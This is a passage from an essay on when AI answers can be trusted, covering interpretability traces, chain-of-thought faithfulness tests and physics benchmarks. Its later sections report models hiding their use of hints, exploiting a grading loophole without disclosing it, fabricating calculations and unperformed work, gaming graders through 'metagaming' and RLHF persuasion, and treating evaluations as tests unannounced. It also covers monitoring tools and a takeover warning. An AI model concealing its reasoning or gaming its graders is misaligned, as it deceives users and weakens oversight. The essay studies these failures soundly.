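The most common faults were in the logic. Models skipped essential steps, calling them "trivial", or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases always held. Such an assumption can lead to correct numbers without a proof, but it can also be false. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 41 × 41.

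The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not. The models also judged proofs poorly. For example, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while experts gave them 0.9.

Checking only the final answer can also make a solution look worse than it is. The model QwQ correctly worked out that the answer to one problem was all even numbers, but gave just "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for putting a single answer in a box.

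The low scores were soon out of date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Google's Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. By 2026, AI systems were producing new proofs that computers could check.

The difference between the two kinds of grading still matters because they measure different success rates. If a model usually gets the right number by extending patterns, a reliabilist can say that its user is justified in believing the number. She is not justified in believing that the model proved it. The gaps in the reasoning are also evidence that the method may fail when a pattern breaks, if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

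### Defining a concept and using it

A user may also judge a model by asking it to explain the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test works for people but can fail for models. When a person can define a haiku, we assume they can recognise one, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A model might define a haiku correctly and still get the examples wrong. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

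In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

In one study, seven models first defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They then had to recognise examples, produce their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing them.

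Mancoridis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples, but the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

The results show that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, were much better at defining concepts than at using them. They show less clearly that the models differ from people. The argument assumes that anyone who can define a concept properly can also apply it, but many people can state the rules of a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad one. Some of the psychology tasks also required judging whether a real online post showed a particular bias, and a sensible person could disagree with the experts about that.

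The models defined nearly every concept correctly, including those they went on to misuse. However the models compare with people, a correct definition does little to help a user tell which answers to trust. She would learn more by asking the model to classify a few examples she can already classify herself, especially if they resemble the case she is unsure about.

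## How Claude adds 36 and 59

A user can learn as little from asking a model how it reached an answer as from asking it for a definition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the preeclampsia experiment, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The activity inside the model showed that it had used a different method.

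The researchers had to look inside the model to learn how it adds, because nobody had programmed a method. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models develop their own strategies during training and that these "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", which makes them opaque in Humphreys's sense.

### Tracing an answer through the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of artificial neurons. Lindsey and colleagues consider single neurons hard to interpret because each one typically has several unrelated functions, so they trained a "replacement model" to reproduce roughly what the neurons do. It uses 30 million features, which are units that are inactive on most text and often respond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 6. They label a feature by looking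 at the passages that activate it.

The researchers then calculate, for one question and one answer, how strongly each active feature affected the other features and the output. They discard the features with little influence, group the remaining ones that have similar meanings, and draw the result as a diagram of steps.

The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it wrote "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The diagram describes the replacement model, so this was only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California features instead. Claude then wrote "Sacramento", so its answer did depend on an intermediate step about the state. The diagram also had a direct link from Dallas to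 Austin, so a shortcut was working alongside the longer route.

This resembles swapping the letters on an X-ray, except that the researchers change something inside the network and leave the question alone.

### Two routes to 95

To find out what the addition features do, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, they found two main routes.

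One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model has memorised the addition table for single digits. It combines the estimate with the last digit to get 95.

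A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to fix the answer. The numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is only 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. In general, if E is the estimate and S is the true sum, the method works whenever

|E − S| < 5

because every other number with the same last digit is then more than 5 away from E. An estimate of 88 would have led to 85, which is wrong by exactly ten. The model does not literally round to the nearest candidate, since its features only make some answers more probable than others. But if this account is right, a tester should expect many of its wrong sums to be out by ten.

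When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. The tens digit stayed the same, which suggests that the two routes are largely separate. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2, so the diagram is incomplete.

### Is 95 a pattern-matched answer?

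Much of the method is memory and approximation, but this answer did not rest on surface resemblance to earlier examples. The same features were active in texts that look nothing like a school sum, including a table of astronomical measurements. In the table, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active where the model predicted that the period would end at minute 45.

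In another text, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for adding 6 and 9 with those for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

The answer 95 is therefore well grounded, even though part of it comes from a memorised table. The table is correct for every pair of digits, and the model combines it with an estimate that depends on the actual numbers. A model that had only memorised the text "36 + 59 = 95" would also have been right, but the memorised text would not have helped it with *Polymer*.

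The description of carrying did not match what the model had done. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying.

If the model is good at such sums, a reliabilist can call the belief that the sum is 95 justified and still reject the belief that the model carried a 1. The model's explanation can still be useful, even though it gives a false account of how the model got the answer. Anyone can check that 6 and 9 make 15 and that 3, 5 and 1 make 9, and a person who does this has a good argument for 95, wherever the argument came from. The false account matters only to someone who uses the explanation as evidence about the model's method, for example to predict how the model will do on the next sum.

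### Familiar names and missing facts

The same work identified a mechanism behind some invented answers. Developers train chatbots to say when they cannot answer, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku a group of features that is active by default produces these replies. When a question names someone familiar, features for known people and known answers suppress the default group.

The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess.

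This mechanism can fail without any interference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it said it could not confidently name one. In Karpathy's case, some of the known-answer features were weakly active. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer.

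The mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, but the user needs to know whether the model has the particular fact. For a question like the one about Jordan, a model that recognizes the name usually has the fact too. But it can recognize a famous person's name without having an obscure fact about them, so the mechanism should let through more invented answers to questions about such facts. Repeated questioning might catch some of these, but the trace shows why the model answered at all.

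The finding does not give an error rate. The Karpathy answer was a single mistake, and the researchers often had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to alter a reply. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The familiar-name features are probably only part of what determines whether the model answers.

### A cosine worked out backwards

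Lindsey and colleagues also examined problems in which the model wrote out its steps before answering. For the square root of 0.64, the trace showed the model working out the square root of 64, as it had written. But the model cannot directly calculate the cosine of 23,423. In one reply it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace showed no sign of calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, the word Magnus applies to chatbots in general.

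In another version, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. The trace showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's answer by 5. The cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the user's answer was wrong, but the model's written steps appeared to confirm it.

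The researchers then changed the answer the user suggested. For the cosine problem, the model's steps consistently led to whatever the user suggested. For the square root, the model always reached 8, although it wavered a little along the way.

The reply repeated the user's own answer, as the horse's taps did for von Osten. The written steps make the mistake harder to notice because they look like a calculation that the model could have got right even if the user had got it wrong.

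The trace is incomplete here too. Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out a hidden calculation behind the answer with the imaginary calculator. They also could not explain why the model used the hint, because their method takes as given which parts of the text the model draws on at each point.

### Does written reasoning show how an answer arose?

Reasoning models write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A faithful chain of thought would make tracing much less necessary, since anyone could read where the answer came from.

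The model explained 36 + 59 after answering, so its explanation is weak evidence about steps written before an answer. Those steps can help produce the answer, but the cosine problem shows that they can still mislead. If a model can do a sum without written steps, its answer need not depend on them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an earlier Anthropic study, found that models wrote less faithful reasoning on easier addition tasks, and that smaller models were often more faithful than larger ones.

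Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, which has harder science questions. They compared a model's answer without a hint to its answer when a hint pointed to a different option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it.

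There were six kinds of hint. Two were social: a user's opinion and an earlier answer attributed to the model. One was a small square beside the correct option in ten worked examples. The other three put the answer in data attached to the question, in what looked like leaked grading code, or in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to it.

According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, the researchers' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. Further training with rewards raised this rate at first, but it soon levelled off, reaching only 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned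 to use the loophole but disclosed it less than 2% of the time.

In the discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a reader objected that following such a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Long problems are different, because a model that needs written steps to solve a problem must do at least some of the real work in them. This is a good reason not to treat 25% as a measure of written reasoning in general. It is less reassuring to someone with one answer, who often cannot tell whether the model needed its steps. The researchers concluded that reading the reasoning can reveal problems but cannot rule them out.

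### The hint tests in 2026

Anthropic later wrote that these tests no longer worked on its newer models because the models had largely stopped using hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) contradicts this. This 2026 project was carried out with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covered thirty models, including ten versions of Claude, and all of them sometimes followed incorrect hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a user's wrong opinion, but it followed the misplaced square on 24% of questions, and the supposedly leaked grading code influenced it most.

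All thirty models disclosed a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The median difference was 34 percentage points, though the test's design may explain part of it. A model that sees a correct hint may mention it and then solve the problem properly, which the test does not count as disclosing that it relied on the hint. Counting every mention reduced the difference to 21 points. A model may also have found the right answer without the hint on a second attempt. Excluding questions that a model ever solved without the hint in repeated attempts reduced the difference to 19 points. These corrections were made separately, so combining them might reduce the difference further.

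The project also casts some doubt on the 2025 figures. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than in the original experiment, and the project found no explanation. R1's faithfulness score also depended on which AI model judged the transcripts. It was close to the original figure when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but much higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed incorrect hints most often, and they rarely disclosed it. However, outsiders can see only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full text mentioned.

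This matters to a doctor who enters her patient's symptoms and says she suspects preeclampsia. If the model agrees and cites only the symptoms, she may take the reply as an independent opinion when it is partly her own. The argument may still be good, and she can check it against what she knows. To find out whether her suspicion affected the answer, she can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning it, or mention a different disease. This test exposed the cosine answer, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

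Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the objection about long problems, which depends on models needing to write out their steps.

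### What a trace adds to a success rate

Reliabilists who follow Lyons classify processes by their algorithm, but they usually cannot do this for a language model because nobody knows its algorithm. A trace can reveal part of it. The answer 95 then belongs to the type "adding by approximate size and last digit", which is much narrower than "answers by Claude" and much broader than "answers to 36 + 59". This type includes the prediction of 1995 for *Polymer*, even though that question does not look like arithmetic, and would exclude an addition problem whose answer the model had memorized.

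Identifying the algorithm does not show that it is reliable. Suppose two models both add this way. The first always estimates the sum to within 4 and is always right. The second is off by more than 5 on a tenth of its sums and gets those wrong. Their diagrams for 36 + 59 could look identical, with a good estimate and the correct last digit. To tell the models apart, someone has to give them other sums and count the mistakes.

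With two-digit addition this is easy, because there are only 10,000 sums. Researchers can sometimes also analyse the algorithm itself over its whole range. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small model, built only to add whole numbers, whose internal workings the researchers fully verified. They then placed it inside a larger untrained model and trained the combination to subtract as well as add. The larger model reused much of the verified part, which left less to check. Full verification is far stronger evidence than a trace of one answer, but the researchers achieved it for a small model with a single, exactly defined task.

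Nobody can list every possible patient, but tracing suggests a way to decide which past cases are relevantly similar, the difficulty Queloz and Beckmann raise. Testers could group past cases by the route the model took, such as from symptoms to one leading disease to a further symptom, and count how often each route led to a correct answer. The doctor would then need to know only which route the model took this time, which can be found before anyone knows the diagnosis.

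This is still only a proposal, and the medical traces in the 2025 work show how difficult it would be. In one, a 45-year-old man had become tired and short of breath, and his ankles swelled in the evenings. The model suggested asking about chest pain, a sensible question because it helps distinguish two kinds of heart trouble. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the trace whether the model had compared the two. They warn that even the clear preeclampsia trace does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

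A simpler internal signal might be enough to justify trusting a particular answer, if someone has measured how well the signal works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports such a signal for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built detectors for the signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of a system's 1,000 answers come from reward hacking, and that a detector flags 40 of those and 19 of the other 950. A flagged answer then has a 68% chance of coming from reward hacking (40 out of 59), and an unflagged answer has about a 1% chance (10 out of 941). The detector has divided answers that looked alike into two groups with very different success rates, although it reveals little about how the model solved any particular problem. A real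 detector would need testing on the kind of task in question.

### How much weight the tools can bear

The 2025 examples are successes that the researchers selected. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model only approximates the original. The researchers add a correction for the difference on each prompt, but nobody can interpret it, so an important step may be hidden there. People then simplify further to make the diagrams that readers see, deciding which features belong together and which matter.

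Because of these gaps, finding a shortcut in a trace is more informative than finding none. If suppressing the user's hint changes the answer to the cosine problem, the answer depended on the hint, whatever else the trace missed, and this is a defeater for that particular answer. But if a trace shows no sign of a shortcut, there may still be one in the part of the computation that the method doesn't capture. Lindsey and colleagues accept this for safety checks, saying that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is not dangerous.

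Newer tools make internal activity easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the relevant information. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. However, the training rewards close reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so the description may still be unfaithful. The researchers therefore checked their main examples with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another tool that identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably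 than its predecessors, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has full understanding of models as its main goal. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its writing and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already uses some of these tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. On monitoring in general, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the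 most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

Most users could not apply these tools to an answer anyway. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand one trace, and longer to test it. The tracing software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) is free, but it only works on models whose internal numbers are public. A doctor who uses a commercial model such as Claude cannot see those numbers, so she would have to rely on the company, or on outsiders it had given access, to tell her how the model produced her answer.

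## Physics calculations where the answer key was wrong

Users who cannot look inside an AI system have to judge it by its record on questions with known answers, but the experts who supply those answers can make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, but the researchers had at first marked several of those 49 wrong because the experts who set the problems had made errors in their own solutions.

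### Fifty unpublished calculations

The project started when the physicist Suvrat Raju asked an AI model a question he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju and his colleagues then asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply. Each problem had to relate to current research, and its answer had to be easy to check but impossible to guess or look up. Some contributors took results from their notes, but more often they altered a problem from one of their recent papers to give it a new answer. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

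The collection contains no important open questions because the organisers advised contributors to publish answers to those instead. They also kept problems that AI systems could solve, because they wanted a fair sample of research calculations rather than a list of the systems' weak points.

One problem asks for the Page time, a quantity that matters in debates about whether information escapes from black holes. A published paper had calculated it for a five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem asks for four dimensions. An author of that paper needed about a day to adapt and solve the equations. Two of the weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

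Physicists often write answers as formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. To make marking simple, the researchers supplied values for the quantities in each problem and asked for numbers. Each system tried every problem without hints, once with web search and once without. With web search, Astra solved 49 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both solved 46.

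A faulty argument can produce a right number, as *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, notes about theoretical physics in general. But matching several digits by chance is very unlikely, so a match is good evidence that most of the calculation was sound. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, Astra often gets the intermediate physics right as well.

### When the model disagreed with the experts

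Astra initially scored nearly 90%. To find out where it had gone wrong on the rest, the researchers showed it the experts' solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra instead identified mistakes in the solutions. The researchers went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own calculations. Every corrected answer matched Astra's. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and that it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

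The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) wrote in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* that the AI's answers had become the "ground truth for testing the experts". If the researchers had used Astra's answers as the standard, its final score would be worthless. But according to Raju's account, which Tabarrok quotes, the experts rechecked their calculations and found the errors there, so the standard was their corrected calculations.

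### Roxanne's fuel gauge

A well-known objection to reliabilism shows why this difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's 2000 version. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no prior reason to think so. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. Both beliefs come from reliable processes, so on Goldman's theory both are justified. She combines them and concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable.

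Each step seems sound, since deduction and generalising from many cases are reliable too. But Roxanne has never checked the tank. Philosophers call her mistake bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

This problem arises for reliabilism and for any other theory on which people can be justified in using a source before they have reasons to think it reliable. Denying that they can be seems to lead to widespread scepticism, because people have to start by trusting something. Philosophers have therefore tried to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure in particular.

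Hilary Kornblith, Michael Titelbaum and others suggest that hers is a no-lose investigation, meaning it could never have counted against the hypothesis. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would still have recorded a success every time she looked.

In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg diagnosed the problem as epistemic feedback. Roxanne infers the fuel levels from her gauge's readings, then uses those levels as evidence that the gauge is reliable. Feedback occurs when intermediate conclusions make the final one more probable than the original evidence did. Suppose half of all gauges are perfect and the other half are right only half the time, but both kinds show much the same range of readings. After ten readings alone, the chance that Roxanne's gauge is perfect is still 50%. If she had also measured the fuel each time and found the gauge right, the chance would be 99.9%, because a bad gauge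 passes ten checks only once in 1,024 attempts. Her reasoning gives her the same 99.9% even though she never measured the fuel.

### Overruling an answer key without going in a circle

If a tester assumes that Astra is reliable and concludes that the answer key must be wrong wherever the two disagree, no answer from Astra can lower its score. Citing the improved score as evidence that Astra is reliable would then repeat Roxanne's mistake.

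Raju's team avoided this, because an expert rechecking a solution could have found nothing wrong with it. The experts were not working blind, though, since Astra had already told the researchers where the alleged errors were. A derivation by someone who had seen neither answer would have been more independent. Still, an expert told that a line has the wrong sign can check that line, and the check does not depend on who raised the doubt. The remaining danger is that a persuasive reply leads an expert to abandon a correct step.

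The checking was also one-sided. It started from the answers marked wrong, so it could raise Astra's score but not lower it. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. Independent calculations hardly ever produce the same wrong number, but some of these calculations had a common source, such as a published paper that both the expert and Astra adapted, and an error in the paper could have ended up in both answers. Some experts had also used AI tools to prepare their solutions. If a similar model helped to write a solution, Astra's agreement with it is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

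Once other evidence has shown that a model is reliable, people may reasonably trust it over an answer key. For example, if the model is right on 98% of the 1,000 questions in a later test, the key is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent, then only the model is right on 98 questions, only the key is right on 18, and both are wrong on 2. The model is right about 83% of the time when they disagree, so someone who has to choose between them should believe the model. But that person should not count those questions as new evidence that the model is reliable, because they already assumed it was when they chose its answers.

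### Other physics tests with faulty answers

Errors like these are common in physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited physicists to audit six collections of problems. In four of them, the physicists examined the 250 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The question or its official answer was faulty in 143 cases. In another 95, a correct answer had been marked wrong. For example, one grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. The model was at fault in the remaining 12 cases.

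The model had not necessarily answered the 143 faulty questions correctly, since some had no definite answer. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The removal alone could account for most or all of that rise, because 47.3% of 202 questions is about 95, which is 82% of the remaining 116. The higher score is a better estimate of how the model does on clear questions, but the physicists had looked for faults only where the model seemed to fail.

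The audit of the CritPt collection is stronger evidence. The physicists did not have the official answers, so they derived their own. They checked 56 of the 70 problems, regardless of what the model had answered. Graded against their answers, GPT-5.6-Sol was right 82.6% of the time with the questions as originally worded. A published evaluation of all 70 problems had given it 32.3%. Roxanne would likewise have needed to measure the fuel without using the gauge.

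Sous (2026), a co-author of the audit, notes in the essay *Is Physics Dead?* that Astra scores no higher than 32% on CritPt as published. A physicist who rejected a calculation by Astra because of that score would be relying on a bad test.

### What 49 out of 50 supports

Astra's 98% comes from only 50 problems, so its true success rate on such problems could be somewhat higher or lower. Statisticians find the exact 95% interval by asking which success rates, p, would make the result very surprising. The lower limit is the rate at which Astra would have only a 2.5% chance of getting 49 or more right:

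50p⁴⁹(1 − p) + p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.894

The upper limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of making any mistake:

1 − p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.9995

The interval therefore runs from about 89% to 99.9%, so Astra could be making a mistake on anywhere from roughly one problem in ten to about one in 2,000. Opus 5.5 got 46 out of 50, which gives an interval from about 81% to 98%, so the test does not show which system is more reliable.

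The calculation treats the problems as independent, but some of them are linked. Four problems about the electronic structure of atoms and solids build on each other, and an early sign error by GLM led to mistakes in several of them. If the 50 problems were only as informative as 40 independent ones, with one failure, the lower limit would fall to about 87%. Each system tried each problem only once, so the test cannot show how often Astra's answer to a given problem would change on repeated attempts.

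To apply the interval to a new question, a user has to assume that the question was drawn in the same way as the 50, just as the doctor in the blood pressure example had to assume this about her next patient. The assumption is reasonable for a physicist who takes a published result, changes the number of dimensions and asks Astra for the new value, because Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, and hers is of the same kind. If she has no sign that anything has gone wrong, a reliabilist can say that she is justified in believing the answer.

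Her case would be weaker in a branch of physics that the collection hardly covers. The organisers invited people they knew, and some fields provide far more problems with checkable answers than others. The collection has seven problems on quantum field theory but only two on particle physics.

### Longer and vaguer questions

A research project can contain many calculations of this kind, and one mistake may ruin the result. If a project needs 20 calculations in a row and Astra gets each right 98% of the time, all 20 will be right about 67% of the time. If Astra's accuracy is at the lower limit of the interval, the figure is 11%. People can improve these odds by checking the work along the way, but someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell how many steps went unchecked.

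Some evidence suggests that small errors do accumulate. The commentary *AI Is Bad at Physics* describes a Peking University study in which AI agents tried to reproduce results from experimental physics papers. The agents easily answered questions about the papers' methods, but small errors in data analysis and simulation kept them from reproducing any paper's full numerical results.

Vague questions cause a different difficulty. The only problem that Astra failed shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The contributor's equation includes fractional derivatives and a time delay, which stretch the usual meaning of "differential equation", and other equations might fit just as well. The researchers would have accepted any equation that matched the curve closely, but no system found one. They kept the problem because physicists often have to work back from imprecise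 data to the process behind it. Astra's 49 successes came from problems that start with the process and ask for the result, so they are little help to a physicist deciding whether to trust its answer to a question like this one.

A model can answer a slightly different question from the one asked, even when the question is clear. Ansari and colleagues examined questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing. One asked for the sum of three numbers, which the model correctly found to be 48, 16 and 128. In all four attempts, it added their reciprocals instead, reporting 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128. In most attempts at another question, it used a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity. The sign was correct for that quantity but wrong for the one in the question. Asking again would probably not have exposed either mistake. A user would do better to check that the model answered her question and that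 any result it borrowed applies to that question.

Someone also has to decide which calculations matter, and Sous argues that this is usually the hardest part of physics. Chandra and colleagues found that current systems are poor at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler one that is just as interesting. Their test could not measure this ability because experts had already chosen the problems.

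### Questions without an agreed answer

Some unsolved problems have no known answer, but a proposed answer would be fairly easy to check. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because people can check the decisive steps of a proposed solution. For questions like these, a user can rely mostly on the check rather than on trust in the model.

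Other research has no such check. Hugging Face, which made *physics-intern*, an AI agent for theoretical physics, explains that the field often has no experiment to correct a wrong idea, at least at first, and is not formal enough for the programs that check mathematical proofs. Raju told Kagan-Kans that people can keep asking AI systems about open research, but "that's not an evaluation."

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a partial way to evaluate research by AI agents. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied one of their papers, an unpublished idea for a follow-up, and a list of conditions that any good follow-up must meet. Nine leading AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

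These results are consistent with Astra's 98%, because writing a research paper takes much more than finishing a calculation. But they show that someone who applied the 98% to everything an AI system writes about physics could be badly wrong.

### The case for extrapolating

Astra could not look up the answers to the 50 problems, so the answer key need not have affected its work. If it succeeds because it uses sound methods carefully, those methods should work just as well when nobody has the answer. This argument is convincing for problems that known methods can solve. The contributors had solved their problems, which showed that known methods were enough, but nobody can be sure of that for an open question.

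Experiments with older models also give some support to extrapolation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained open models on easy questions, such as science questions for eight-year-olds, and tested them on harder ones, up to university level. They often did about as well as models trained on the hard questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the often incorrect answers of a much weaker model. GPT-4 became more accurate than the weaker model, so it had not simply learned to copy that model's mistakes.

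Both teams could measure success only because they had the right answers to the hard questions. Their results make it more plausible that a model can be reliable somewhat beyond what its teachers can judge, but they cannot show that it is reliable on questions nobody can answer.

### Rewarding truth and rewarding approval

The main argument against extrapolation is that developers train a model by rewarding answers that people or programs approve. The model has to be right to win approval when the graders can recognise a mistake, but when they can't, it can also win approval by being convincing. A model that has learned to be right and one that has learned to win approval would do equally well on every question the graders can judge, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores on those questions.

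Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 700 of which are right. Graders approve all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, 790 in total. After more training, the model still gets 700 right, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the graders now approve 60% of them. The approval rate has risen from 79% to 88%, but the share of approved answers that are right has fallen from 89% to 80%. The graders' approval is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right.

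*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training models with human feedback can make people more likely to accept their wrong answers. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers, which the graders did not.

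Those models are now old, but the concern remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. Discussing its safety tests, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Many of the papers in Welleck's experiment looked like research but reported work that nobody had done, as one would expect from systems that had learned to satisfy a hurried reader. However, the experiment did not trace the cause, and the agents may simply have been unable to do the work.

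Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Even someone who doubts his forecast can accept this as a reason to distrust answers that no grader could have judged.

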